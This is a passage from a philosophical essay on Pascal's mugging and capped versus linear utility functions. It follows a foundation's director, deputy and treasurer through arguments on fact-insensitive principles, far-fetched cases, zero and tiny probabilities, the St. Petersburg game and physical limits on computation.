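Cohen's main target was John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* appeared in 1971. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it. He let them know general facts about psychology and economics, because without such facts they would have no basis for choosing. If one such fact were that talented people work harder for higher pay and that everyone benefits when they do, they could reasonably accept some inequality. Rawls wrote that only "the conditions of our life as we know it" could justify a conception of justice, in a sentence quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Rescuing Justice and Equality*.

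Cohen would say that the fact about incentives supports inequality only when combined with further principles. Johannsen reconstructs the reasoning from two of them, that citizens should make their society equal and that they should promote one another's interests. If strict equality would make everyone worse off, the sensible policy changes to permitting only the inequalities that benefit everyone, while both principles stay the same.

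Rawls's defenders disagree about how much to concede to Cohen. In *Cohen and Rawlsian Constructivism*, Mandle (2003) argues that Rawls never held the view Cohen attacks. Bertram suggests that a follower of Rawls could grant that some principles don't rest on facts. The follower could still say that Rawls's imagined choice is the best way to discover those principles, and that it produces the rules people need in practice.

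Ronzoni and Valentini accept that the chain ends in a principle free of facts, but they think it could be a principle about how to theorize rather than how to act. A philosopher might use a procedure like Rawls's because it does not assume that moral truths exist independently of us. She avoids that assumption because nobody has a compelling proof for or against it, and her final, fact-free principle is that one should not build a theory on claims that go beyond what anyone can know. Cohen objected that Rawls's procedure also relies on the moral idea that people are free and equal. Ronzoni and Valentini answer that people who cannot prove their moral views to one another have reason to negotiate on equal terms anyway. The treasurer could similarly say that nobody should build a theory of value on guesses about 10^15 or 10^30 lives, without claiming that the larger number has no more value.

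Pogge, in *Cohen to the Rescue*, distinguishes internal from external sensitivity to facts. "Make people as happy as possible" is internally sensitive, because what it requires of a doctor or a farmer depends on their circumstances. A principle is externally sensitive if facts determine whether it is valid, and Cohen denied that basic principles are sensitive in this way. But an externally sensitive principle can easily be reworded as an internally sensitive one. "Allow some inequality", which is valid only where incentives matter, becomes "where incentives matter, allow some inequality", which is arguably valid everywhere. If rewording is enough to free a principle from facts, Cohen's conclusion is true but not very interesting. Kofman (2012) makes this objection in *How Insensitive*, arguing that such a rewording is trivial and explains nothing.

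Miller (2013), in *Political philosophy for Earthlings*, takes up Cohen's challenge to find a fact that supports a principle by itself. His example is the principle that people should have as much liberty as is compatible with the same liberty for others. This principle makes sense for humans because they can make self-conscious choices about how to live. A cow cannot imagine being in another field, so a farmer who gives her no choice of fields does not deprive her of anything that matters morally. If humans were like cows in this respect, we would have no reason to propose the principle. Miller thinks pointing this out is already an explanation. Cohen could add that any creature capable of self-conscious choice ought to be free, but Miller replies that this only restates the principle in more general terms.

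Miller's example shows that a principle can fail to apply in some cases. The liberty principle doesn't apply to cows, so it isn't wrong about them. It would suit the treasurer if a utility function could also be limited in this way. But the director cannot compare the project with the vaccines if her function is undefined for 10^30 saved lives.

Answering a question about bizarre examples, Pogge (2007) traced the disagreement to different ideas of what morality is. Some philosophers, he wrote, see it as a timeless system that covers all agents in all possible worlds, so even the strangest imaginary creatures can serve as counterexamples. Others see it as a human construction that helps people living at the same time settle their differences peacefully. They might refuse even to ask what we would owe one another if the world had only five million people, since it will never again be so thinly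 populated. He added that many philosophers hold views between these two.

### Hare's two levels

R. M. Hare (1981), in *Moral Thinking*, held that people need both kinds of principle. At what he called the intuitive level, they follow fairly simple rules, such as telling the truth and keeping promises, which they have learned to apply without much thought. At the critical level, they work out what would be best given all the facts, and use this thinking to choose the everyday rules and settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could do all his thinking at the critical level. Human beings can't do this because they have too little time and information and are too prone to making excuses for themselves.

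For someone who makes mistakes, a simple rule can be better than case-by-case judgment even though the rule is sometimes wrong. Suppose that in 990 of every 1,000 situations, keeping a promise does one unit more good than breaking it, and that in the other 10, breaking it does five units more good. Someone who always keeps her promises loses 50 units compared with the archangel. If she judged each case separately, she might recognize all 10 exceptions but also talk herself into breaking a tenth of the promises she should keep, and so lose 99 units.

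On this account, the treasurer is right about everyday rules. A hospital director can treat every life as equally valuable for her whole career without asking whether that rule holds for 10^30 lives. The deputy is right about critical thinking, which has to cover every case because its purpose is to explain what makes the everyday rules good. The two contradict each other only if both are talking about everyday rules or both about critical thinking. The foundation therefore needs to decide whether its utility function is an everyday rule or a statement of what it ultimately values.

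Even if its rule is an everyday one, the foundation cannot always ignore unlikely cases when choosing it. Suppose that, in one situation in a million, breaking a promise would do a billion units more good than keeping it. Over 1,000 situations, following the strict rule would lose an extra million units on average, and the person who judged each case separately would do far better if she recognized the exceptional one. An everyday rule can leave out rare cases only if the stakes in them are not too high. With a linear utility function and no limit on the number of lives, nothing guarantees this. So the treasurer can't rely on Hare's distinction unless he has another reason to think the stakes are limited.

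Hare used the two levels to answer the objection about slavery. In *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979), he imagined an island where slaves lived better than the free but very poor people of a neighboring island. He accepted that a utilitarian might have to approve of slavery there. But he argued that people are right to condemn slavery without exception, because real slavery is nothing like this. He thought that critical thinking must still give an answer about the island, but that people's horror at it was no evidence against the utilitarian answer, since they had acquired that reaction in a world where slavery causes misery.

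### Whether verdicts on far-fetched cases are evidence

In *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011), the philosopher Jakob Elster considered two reasons for excluding strange cases. One is that moral principles are meant to guide action in this world, so it doesn't matter if they fail in another. The other is that our intuitions about strange cases are unreliable. One example from this literature, mentioned in Improbable Research's *Conceivabilism, inconceivabilism and someone with 200 arms and legs* (2015), is a human body with a pair of spare eyes in its shoulders. This case can help us understand our objection to forced eye transplants. If taking a spare eye for a blind person seems less outrageous than taking one of somebody's only two, then part of our objection depends on how human bodies happen to be built.

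In a passage of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that *Experiment THIS!* quotes, Derek Parfit distinguished "deeply impossible" cases, which break the laws of nature, from merely technically impossible ones, which nobody yet has the means to bring about. The mugger's magic powers are probably deeply impossible, while a project that saves 10^30 lives might be only technically impossible. Parfit thought that even a deeply impossible case could be useful, depending on the question being asked. Einstein, for example, learned something by imagining that he traveled beside a beam of light, which the laws of physics forbid.

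In *Real People* (1988), Kathleen Wilkes complained that philosophers leave out the background readers need to judge their cases. One of her examples was the suggestion that people might split like amoebas. She asked how often this would happen, whether people could predict it, and what would become of their marriages, debts and promises. A scientist who changes one thing in an experiment tries to keep the rest constant and knows roughly what the rest includes. A philosopher who imagines that people split changes many other things without specifying them, so readers fill in the details themselves and may be judging different cases.

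Missing detail is a bigger problem for some questions than for others. *Experiment THIS!* notes that *Star Trek* stories are easier to use for moral questions than for economic ones. Machines there can make almost anything, and it is hard to work out how an economy would function without scarcity. The mugger's threat also lacks detail. He doesn't say who the 3↑↑↑↑3 people are, what their lives are like, or whether many of them are exact copies of one another, and any of these might affect how bad their deaths would be.

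A case can also be strange in only one respect. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a machine that saves children when someone puts $500 into it. Pogge defends the example because everything else in it is familiar. Because the machine is certain to work, readers can set aside doubts about whether aid charities are effective and ask only whether rich people have a duty to help. The stipulated chances in the standard gamble serve a similar purpose. Allen Stairs, who answered the same question as Pogge, was less sure about Judith Thomson's example of "people seeds" that drift through the air and grow into embryos in the upholstery. He doubted that we know what our moral views would be in such a world.

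*How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) borrows two ideas from the social sciences to describe these problems. An experiment has internal validity if it tests the factor it is meant to test, and external validity if its result carries over to other settings. The paper concludes that imaginary cases can fail in both ways, but that this is not a decisive reason to stop using them. The mugger's threat has poor internal validity as a test of linear utility. Most people refuse to pay because they think he is lying, and telling them to assume a tiny probability that he is honest may not remove that reaction, so their refusal reveals little about how much they would care about 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths. The deputy's comparison of 10^15 lives with 10^30 has better internal validity because she stipulates the chances, but it depends on people's ability to tell the two numbers apart.

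There is some reason to doubt that people can judge cases involving enormous numbers. In the online discussion of Yudkowsky's later essay *Pascal's Muggle*, a reader objected that human values did not evolve to handle numbers like 3↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky writes in the essay that he has several times seen people describe an enormous number from one of his examples as "a billion". Someone who makes that mistake and then says how bad so many deaths would be is judging a billion deaths.

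However, judgments about ordinary cases are not always reliable either. Miller, in *Doing Political Philosophy*, complains that philosophers adjust their supposedly raw intuitions to fit theories they already hold. His example is desert. Most people think it fair for someone to receive what she has earned by her work, but philosophers who already doubt that anyone is truly responsible for her actions tend to leave this judgment out of their evidence. Miller recommends comparing philosophers' intuitions with everyone else's, which is easier for ordinary cases than for 3↑↑↑3 lives, because hardly anyone outside philosophy has a settled opinion about the latter.

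### Being true and being knowable

The remark about evolution could mean that our judgments about such numbers are unreliable, or that our values do not apply to them. Only the first reading is about what we can know, and on that reading a principle might still be true of a case even though nobody can tell that it is.

Thomas Hurka drew a similar distinction in a comment on Mandle's *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009). Someone who sees a ball fall has good reason to believe that it fell, but her seeing it does not explain why it fell. Gravity explains that, even if she has never heard of it. In the same way, a basic principle might explain why slavery is wrong, while our confidence that slavery is wrong is part of our evidence for the principle. Mandle had objected that we are most certain of moral judgments about people like us in circumstances like ours, and Cohen admitted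 that it would be bewildering to say which principles we would accept for beings who lived only 24 hours. Hurka's point is that this need not trouble Cohen, whose claim was about what makes principles true, not how we discover them. Mandle replied that he still did not see how explaining why a moral principle is true differed from justifying one's belief in it.

If Hurka is right, unreliable intuitions give the director a reason to be unsure about the value of 10^30 lives, but no reason to cap it. Her uncertainty may not even lead her to choose the vaccines. Suppose she is 99 percent confident in the capped function and 1 percent confident in the linear one. Both assign the same value to every outcome up to 10^15 lives, so it is natural to put them on the same scale and average them, weighted by her confidence in each. The capped function gives the project a value of 10^-5 and the linear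 function gives it 10^10, so the average is about 10^8, still 100,000 times the value of the vaccines. The treasurer will object that she is now basing her decision on a theory she hardly believes, much as Pascal gave up his wallet because of a story he hardly believed. He can reject the averaging, but then he needs another rule for acting when he is unsure what things are worth.

He could also read the remark about evolution in its other sense and say there is nothing here to be unsure about. This answer fits the idea that people make moral principles rather than discover them. Chris Bertram, in another comment on Mandle's essay, expected Rawls's followers to defend that idea. This answer also fits the common view that utility measures preference. If nobody has any preference about 3↑↑↑3 lives, even after careful thought, then the linear and capped functions may describe human values equally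 well. But an agent who gives that outcome any probability above zero still needs to assign it a utility, and on this view she would have to choose that utility herself.

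## Whether physics can rule a scenario out

The treasurer would not have to put a value on 3↑↑↑3 lives if he could show that so many lives are impossible. Physics seems a good place to look for a proof. A person needs matter and energy, and so does a computer that simulates a person. If the usable supply of either is finite, so is the number of people who could ever live. Even a linear utility function would then have a maximum, and the treasurer could stop defending his cap.

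### Kinds of impossibility

People call things impossible for different reasons. Saving a number of people that is both odd and even is logically impossible, because the description contradicts itself. Flipping a coin infinitely many times in an hour, with each flip taking half as long as the one before, is logically possible but physically impossible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes, the coin would eventually have to spin faster than light. Building a computer out of a whole galaxy may break no law of nature, but it is practically impossible because nobody has the means. A fair coin landing heads 100 times in a row is possible but very improbable, with about one chance in 10^30.

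In an expected-utility calculation, these distinctions matter only if they affect the probabilities. An outcome with probability p and utility U adds p × U to the total. This is zero if p is exactly zero and U is finite, but a large enough U can make up for any positive p, however small. An agent whose utility is linear in lives saved prefers a chance p of saving N lives to saving 1,000 for certain if N is more than 1,000/p. That threshold is 10^23 lives if p is 10^-20 and 10^123 lives if p is 10^-120, and both numbers are negligible beside 3↑↑↑3. If utility has an upper bound, some positive probabilities are also too small to matter, but the treasurer was hoping to use physics to avoid having to defend a bound.

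The rules of probability demand a zero only for contradictions, and people can't always recognize those. Someone who has not done the calculation can reasonably give one chance in ten to the claim that the 10^30th digit of pi is a 7, although the claim is either necessarily true or necessarily false. A physical impossibility has probability zero only on the assumption that the laws of nature are what we think they are:

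P(outcome) = P(laws hold) × 0 + P(laws fail) × P(outcome, given that they fail)

If the treasurer thinks there is a one in a million chance that the relevant laws are wrong, and a one in 10^30 chance of the outcome if they are wrong, the outcome has a probability of 10^-36. That is small enough to ignore for most purposes, but not for a linear agent who faces Pascal's mugger.

### The St. Petersburg game

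Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version of the St. Petersburg game in 1713. In the standard version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and then pays the player 2^n dollars, where n is the number of flips. The player has a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on. Each possible number of flips adds one dollar to the expected payoff:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

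The sum grows without limit, although every prize is finite. A player who cared only about expected winnings would pay any price for a ticket, even though half the players win $2 and three quarters win no more than $4. The mathematician Cramér, who simplified the game in 1728, proposed a cap much like the treasurer's. He thought a sensible man would get no more pleasure from an enormous prize than from 10 or 20 million coins. Later writers restored the puzzle for anyone whose utility has no upper bound by paying the prizes in units of utility.

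The puzzle also disappears if the bank has limited money. Suppose the bank has 2^40 dollars, about 1.1 trillion, and hands over everything it has if the game lasts more than 40 flips. The first 40 possible results each add a dollar to the expected payoff. A longer game has a 2^-40 chance and pays 2^40 dollars, so it adds one more. The total is $41, and doubling the bank's wealth would raise it by only a dollar. A course note also called *The St Petersburg Paradox* uses prizes that start at $1, and by its formula a ticket is worth less than $8 if the casino has $10,000.

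Richard Jeffrey therefore dismissed the game. He wrote that anyone who offers it is a liar because "he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several replies. The bank does not need the money in advance, since it can wait until the flipping ends and then raise the finite sum it owes. A central bank could let the winner fill in a blank check. Jeffrey answered that the resulting inflation would make the largest prizes nearly worthless. But the prizes need not be money. Robert Aumann suggested they could be religious or aesthetic experiences, and one can imagine a machine that produces any experience the player likes. If the flipping takes too long, a dart thrown at a line can replace the coin. Landing in the first half of the line counts as one flip, landing in the next quarter counts as two, and so on.

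These replies deal with banks and coins, but Jeffrey could make the same point about experiences. For a large enough n, a brain or machine that can have an experience worth 2^n units may need more matter than exists.

Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson (2012) reply to Jeffrey while granting nearly all of his argument. Suppose the player is almost certain that the bank has only 2^40 dollars but assigns a probability of 10^-100 to its having unlimited money. The game's expected payoff is then (1 − 10^-100) × 41 + 10^-100 × ∞, which is infinite. It remains infinite for any smaller probability above zero.

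The infinity comes from extremely long runs of flips. If the chance of an unlimited bank is 10^-100, the first N flips under that hypothesis add only N × 10^-100 dollars to the expected value. They don't add a full dollar until N reaches 10^100, when the prize is a number with about 3 × 10^99 digits. To rule out the infinity, the player would therefore have to know that the bank has a limit somewhere, not just that very large banks are unlikely.

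Jeffrey was surely right about real banks. But he knew about banks, and about how much matter the world contains, from experience. People learned the laws of nature from observation too, and have revised them before. Even if the treasurer says his utility function was never meant for a universe where those laws fail, he still needs a probability that he lives in one. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* points out that even someone highly confident that infinite value is impossible can't be completely sure of it.

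*Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?*, an online essay, argues that the probability of the mugger's story falls fast enough to cancel the growing stakes. A reader made a similar objection to it, that one should give some probability to the argument being wrong, and that this is enough to make the expected utilities unbounded again. The author replied that this proves too much, since by the same reasoning a string of nonsense words with 3↑↑↑↑3 in the middle would count as a mugging. He also thought that he could never make his probabilities add up to one if he had to allow for error in each of them. His complaint is fair, since nobody has a good theory of how to allow for mistakes in one's own reasoning, but it is no reason to think that the chance of a mistake is zero.

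### Whether anything possible can have probability zero

Some philosophers hold that a rational person gives probability zero only to what she has completely ruled out. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, calls this principle regularity and examines the arguments for it, most of which come from David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. If regularity is correct, the treasurer cannot rationally give the mugger's story probability zero just because it conflicts with the known laws of physics.

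One argument is that a person who gives a theory zero probability can never learn that it is true. When she gets new evidence, she multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by a factor that depends on how well it predicted the evidence. Zero times any factor is zero, so a cosmologist who started with zero probability for a theory could never come to accept it, whatever her telescope showed. Skyrms added that she should also think it fair to give away a ticket that pays a dollar if the theory is true, even though she could lose a dollar by doing so and could not gain anything.

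Easwaran rejects both arguments. Selling the ticket has an expected value of zero, the same as doing nothing, but the seller can break the tie by noticing that she can only lose. As for stubbornness, a person can come to believe something that had probability zero if she learns something else that also had probability zero. This requires probabilities conditional on events of probability zero. The usual definition makes these zero divided by zero, but Karl Popper and others showed how to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division.

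He also describes possible events whose probability seems to be zero. Suppose someone throws a dart at a board so that it is equally likely to land anywhere, and consider the vertical line through the board's center. If a strip around this line is 1/n as wide as the board, the dart's center has a 1/n chance of landing in it. The line lies inside every such strip, so the chance of hitting it is below 1/n for every n. Yet the dart's center must land on some vertical line, and nothing prevents it from landing on this one. Similarly, the chance that a fair coin lands heads forever is smaller than 2^-n for every n.

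Lewis and Skyrms wanted to give such events infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. That would help the treasurer almost as much as a zero, because an infinitesimal multiplied by any finite utility is still infinitesimal and could only break a tie. But Timothy Williamson (2007), in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?*, argued that the probabilities can't be infinitesimal either. Let p be the chance that a fair coin lands heads forever. Suppose a second fair coin is first tossed at the same time as the first coin's second toss. The second coin's chance of landing heads forever is also p, since it makes no difference when the tossing starts. From its second toss onward, the first coin is tossed at the same times as the second, so its chance of landing heads on all of those tosses is p too. To land heads forever, the first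 coin must also land heads on its first toss, which makes the chance p/2. But that chance was p by definition, so p equals p/2 and must be zero.

Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replied that the argument is mistaken, and that someone who uses infinitesimals can keep regularity and give up the assumption that shifting the sequence by one toss leaves its probability unchanged. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* shows that keeping regularity has a serious drawback. If every possible outcome gets a positive probability, moving or rotating a set of outcomes as a rigid whole can change its probability, so physical laws that are the same at every place and time could not determine the chances.

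The critics have a good case about darts and coins, but it doesn't help the treasurer. In those cases, infinitely many equally likely possibilities share a total probability of one. The hypothesis that some computer could run forever isn't one of a set like that. *Pascal’s Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* considers giving it probability zero, much as a random number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being a fraction. The author hesitates because an infinite loop is one of the easiest things to program, so endless computation looks simple.

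The charge of stubbornness is also stronger here than with darts, because the evidence about the universe's future consists of ordinary telescope readings, each of which had a positive probability beforehand. If a cosmologist initially gave a scenario zero probability, such readings could never change her mind, and Easwaran's reply would not apply to her.

### Leaving tiny probabilities out

The treasurer could instead admit that the probability is positive and ignore it. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything below one chance in 10,000 as "morally impossible". Mortality tables put the odds against a 56-year-old man dying within a day at 10,189 to 1, and Buffon observed that a man of that age who feels healthy doesn't worry about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even if people ignore a risk, it doesn't follow that they should. Also, a shuffled pack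 of cards can end up in about 8 × 10^67 orders, each far less likely than one in 10,000, so someone who ignored every outcome that unlikely would have none left.

Nicholas Smith (2014) defends a more careful rule. He argues that for any gamble in any decision, there is some probability threshold below which a person may ignore outcomes without being irrational. Decision theorists already ignore outcomes of probability zero, and nobody can be required to apply a rule with infinite precision, so a small margin around zero must be acceptable. Smith lets the threshold vary from case to case. A fixed threshold would let ignored small risks add up to a large one. For example, someone who ignored every one-in-a-million chance of death would accept such a risk for a penny. If she did this a million times, she would take on a 63 percent chance of dying in exchange for $10,000.

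Even if Smith's argument works, it shows only that people may ignore tiny probabilities. Someone who chooses to count them and pays a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game doesn't break any of Smith's rules. Yoaav Isaacs (2016) also showed that Smith's rule, together with another principle Smith accepts, sometimes leads a person to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

Bradley Monton (2019) goes further in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that people who maximize expected utility will, in some situations, very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. He concludes that they should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Lara Buchak instead gives small probabilities less weight, for example by squaring them, so that a 1/8 chance counts as 1/64. But larger prizes can make up for the smaller weights, so she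 too needs to treat probabilities below some point as zero.

Specifying exactly what to ignore is surprisingly hard. Suppose one grant saves 1,000 lives for certain, and another does the same but also has one chance in 10^20 of saving a million more. The second is plainly better, but someone who ignores every very improbable outcome would rank them equally. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* explains that using the ignored outcomes as tie-breakers fixes simple cases like this but fails in more complicated ones. Some rules that ignore improbable states of the world, instead of improbable outcomes, lead a person to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

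The same essay describes another method, ranking a gamble's outcomes from best to worst and ignoring only the two ends. This handles the cards better. In a lottery with a million equally likely prizes, a person who ignores a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each end leaves out the best 1,000 prizes and the worst 1,000, but still counts the other 998,000. If she ignores the top 2^-20 of probability in the St. Petersburg game, she leaves out everything after the 20th flip and values a ticket at about $20.

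People often lack evidence precise enough to fix the probability of a very unlikely outcome, and Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that this sometimes justifies rounding it down to zero. For example, the director's 10^30-life project is far better than the vaccines at one chance in 10^20 and ten times worse at one in 10^28, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show which figure is right. But if her evidence is that poor, the true figure could also be one in 10^15, so she needs a further reason to round down instead of up.

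How much a threshold excludes depends on where it is set. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that ignoring tiny probabilities does not undermine longtermism, the view that the far future matters most morally, even though longtermists often argue from small chances of affecting enormous numbers of people.

All these proposals change the rule for choosing but not the utility function. Suppose the director had a linear function and ignored every chance below one in 10^15. She would fund the vaccines, as the treasurer does with his capped function. But they would still disagree about whether to give up 10^15 certain lives for an even chance of 10^30, because neither probability is small enough to ignore. If the treasurer finds that he would take the even chance too, he was objecting to tiny probabilities and didn't need a cap.

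### How much computation the known laws allow

If the mugger means to simulate his victims, the number he can threaten depends on how much computing is possible. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a region of space can hold only so much information. For a sphere of radius R that contains total energy E, including the energy equivalent of its mass, the limit in bits is

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

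where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. A one-kilogram computer with a radius of 10 centimeters could store at most about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. The Bekenstein bound restricts memory, not running time. But a computer with finite memory has only finitely many states, so unless it keeps growing it must eventually repeat itself.

Energy also limits how fast a system can compute. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed in 1998 that a system can perform at most about 6 × 10^33 operations a second for each joule of energy it has. In *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002), Seth Lloyd applied this limit to the observable universe, which has roughly 10^70 joules of energy and is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. He concluded that it can have performed no more than about 10^120 operations so far. Multiplying the rounded figures here gives about 24 times as many, but such estimates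 are rough.

We can turn this into lives if we assume that a simulated person counts as a person. If a brain performs 10^17 operations a second, which is a high estimate, an 80-year life takes about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. 10^120 operations would therefore be enough to simulate about 4 × 10^93 lives. A St. Petersburg game that paid out in lives and stopped at that number would have an expected payout of only about 312 lives.

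With a limit like this, the mugger could not carry out his threat, since even a tower of four threes has trillions of digits. But the limit doesn't help the treasurer's argument about the foundation's grant. The project the director is considering would save 10^30 people, and the limit is more than 10^63 times as high. The treasurer needs a cap below 10^23 to prefer the vaccines, and Lloyd's calculation doesn't provide one.

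Lloyd's figure covers only the past. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman estimated a limit on future computation. Astronomers found in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and they use the term "dark energy" for whatever causes the acceleration. If its density stays constant, distant galaxies will recede so fast that light from them can never reach us, so any civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy. The acceleration also gives space a minimum temperature of roughly 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero. At that temperature, erasing one bit of memory uses at least about 2 × 10^-53 joules. A civilization can therefore process only a finite amount of information, which Krauss and Starkman put at about 10^120 bits.

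A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid using the energy that erasure requires, but its memory would still be finite. Physicists estimate that the region within such a horizon can hold around 10^122 bits, which gives it about 2^(10^122) possible states. Even if the computer could pass through every state before repeating one, it would take fewer steps than a tower of five threes.

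### Ways around the limit

The limit on future computing depends on assumptions that could be false. Before anyone knew that the universe's expansion was accelerating, Freeman Dyson's *Time Without End* (1979) described how life might think forever on a finite store of energy. On his assumptions, a thought uses less energy at a lower temperature. Suppose a civilization has a million thoughts using one unit of energy, then halves its temperature and has another million using half a unit, and so on. The total energy used is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2, while the number of thoughts grows without limit. Each round takes longer than the last, and the civilization must hibernate for longer and longer periods to get rid of its waste heat.

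This requires the surroundings to keep cooling toward absolute zero and some form of matter to last forever. Constant dark energy would rule it out, because the temperature would stop falling. Krauss and Starkman argued in 2000 that even without accelerating expansion, a finite system could not keep having new thoughts forever. Dyson later accepted this for life that works like a digital computer, but he thought life that stored information in continuously varying quantities might escape this limit.

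Dyson's scheme might become possible again if dark energy faded away. In March 2025 the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), in Arizona, published results from about 15 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with supernovae and the radiation left over from the Big Bang, the data fit a changing dark energy better than a constant one. The preference was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova catalogue. Physicists usually wait for 5 before claiming a discovery. Noise alone would produce a gap that large about once in 200 tries at 2.8 and once in 37,000 at 4.2. In November 2025 astronomers who had recalibrated the supernovae behind the highest figure reduced it to 3.2.

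Confirmation that dark energy is weakening would not show that it will vanish. It might settle at a lower density, and a density 100 times lower would make the minimum temperature only 10 times lower. Each computation would then take less energy, but the total amount of computation would still be finite. Dark energy might instead become negative and make the universe collapse. The formula that astronomers fit to their data describes how dark energy has changed so far, and nobody can safely extend it trillions of years into the future.

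Another possibility is that space is infinite. Measurements by the Planck satellite show that space is flat to within a fraction of a percent. Flat space may go on forever, but a large enough finite universe would look the same to us. If space is infinite and has galaxies throughout, infinitely many people may exist. This would not make arbitrarily long computations possible, because most regions of an accelerating universe can never exchange results. The director could not help the people in those regions either, so infinite space alone would not raise the stakes of her grants.

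Einstein's theory of gravity has solutions in which a computer can run forever by its own clock while an observer waits only a finite time by hers for the answer. These are called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, after the philosophers of physics David Malament and Mark Hogarth. The exact equations for a rotating black hole describe one, in which the computer stays outside and the observer falls in. Signals from the computer's whole endless future can reach her before she crosses the inner horizon, a boundary deep inside the black hole.

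A real black hole would have to resemble this ideal one, and the computer would need unlimited energy and memory. More seriously, the effect that fits an endless future into a finite wait also makes the energy of incoming light rise without limit as the observer approaches the inner horizon. Most physicists expect this to destroy the inner horizon in any real black hole. According to Stephen Hawking's calculations, black holes also evaporate, so the computer could not run forever. Physics seems to rule out this route, although physicists still lack an accepted theory of gravity for such extreme conditions.

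Finally, our universe might be a simulation running in another universe with different laws. The limit of 10^120 operations would then apply only inside the simulation and not to whoever runs it. This is roughly what the mugger claims. For the threat to matter, the outer universe would have to exist, allow unbounded computation and contain someone who responds to what we do. There is no evidence for any of this, but it is hard to see what observation inside our universe could refute it.

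*Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* points out that if the mugger did have an unlimited computer, his threat would hardly matter, because one could overpower him, take over the machine and use it to give happy lives to 3↑↑↑↑↑3 people. The chance of success would be small, but it need not shrink as the number of people grows.

Some of these possibilities are more far-fetched than others. Suppose a cosmologist gives dark energy one chance in ten of fading away completely, and gives Dyson's scheme one chance in a hundred of working if it does. Her probability for unbounded computation is then one in 1,000, which is higher than the probability most people give to their house burning down this year. The treasurer wanted a utility function that is right for situations that could plausibly occur. On the cosmologist's figures, a universe with no limit on the number of lives could plausibly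 occur, even if the chance that a particular grant would affect those lives is far smaller.

### What a measurement can change

New data from DESI could move the cosmologist's estimate from one in 1,000 to one in 100, or to one in a million. The director should change her probabilities accordingly, but not her judgment that saving 10^30 people is twice as good as saving 10^15. A colleague with linear utility would judge it 10^15 times as good, so the two could disagree about the grant even if they agreed about all the physics, including every future measurement.

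A discovery in physics can affect the value of an outcome by showing what the outcome would contain. The Bekenstein bound, for example, limits how many different states a human brain can be in. Combined with the limit on how fast those states can change, it implies that the number of different 80-year human lives is smaller than a tower of five threes. If the mugger's victims are people like us and live under our physical laws, almost all of them must be exact duplicates of one another, even in their thoughts. The director could not learn from any measurement whether the death of a second, identical person is as bad as the death of the first.

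## What people would want in a vastly larger world

Suppose the cosmologist reports that dark energy will fade away, that Dyson's scheme works, and that nothing limits how many people could eventually live. The director now lives in the vast world that her deputy had asked her to imagine. Supporters and critics of linear utility both appeal to what she would want in this situation, but they expect opposite answers.

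### Why each further life might count in full

Someone born into the vast world after 10^50 other people loves his children and dreads dying as much as anyone alive today. The number of other people makes no difference to how his life goes for him. If the director cares about people for their own sake, she seems to have no reason to care less about him than about the first person she helped.

Another argument for linear utility is based on what the people at risk would choose. Suppose 1,000 people are drowning, and a rescuer can either save one of them, picked at random, or take a 1 percent chance of saving them all. Each swimmer has a 0.1 percent chance of survival if the rescuer saves one person and a 1 percent chance if she gambles, so all 1,000 want her to gamble. Now suppose the vaccines would save 1,000 people picked at random from the same 10^30 whom the project might save. Each of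 them would have one chance in 10^27 of being saved with the vaccines and one in 10^20 with the project, so all of them would choose the project. The treasurer can point out that the children who need vaccines are different people and would choose the vaccines. But his capped function favors the vaccines whether or not the two groups are different, so that difference can't justify the function.

An example with an urn shows which step a person with a bounded utility function has to reject. Suppose a plan saves 1,000 people, including Bob, if ball 1 is drawn from an urn of 100. Changing the plan so that ball 2 saves Bob instead seems to make no difference, since the two balls are equally likely. We can keep moving people until every ball saves ten. The plan now saves ten people for certain, which is better than saving one for certain, so the original 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 must also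 be better than saving one for certain. Someone whose utility is already flattening out at these numbers would say that moving Bob improved the plan, because his rescue is worth more when fewer people are rescued with him. It is hard to see how she could justify that to Bob, whose chance of being saved is 1 percent either way.

The claim that utility is almost linear over small changes is weaker than the claim that it is linear everywhere, but the two are easy to confuse. A donor should probably pay ten times as much to save 20,000 birds as to save 2,000, because both numbers are a tiny fraction of all birds, and a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight. The same applies to most decisions about human lives. A bounded function can therefore be nearly linear for every choice a charity has ever faced, so we can't infer from our confidence about those choices what to think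 about a choice that settles the whole future.

### A gamble with everyone's future

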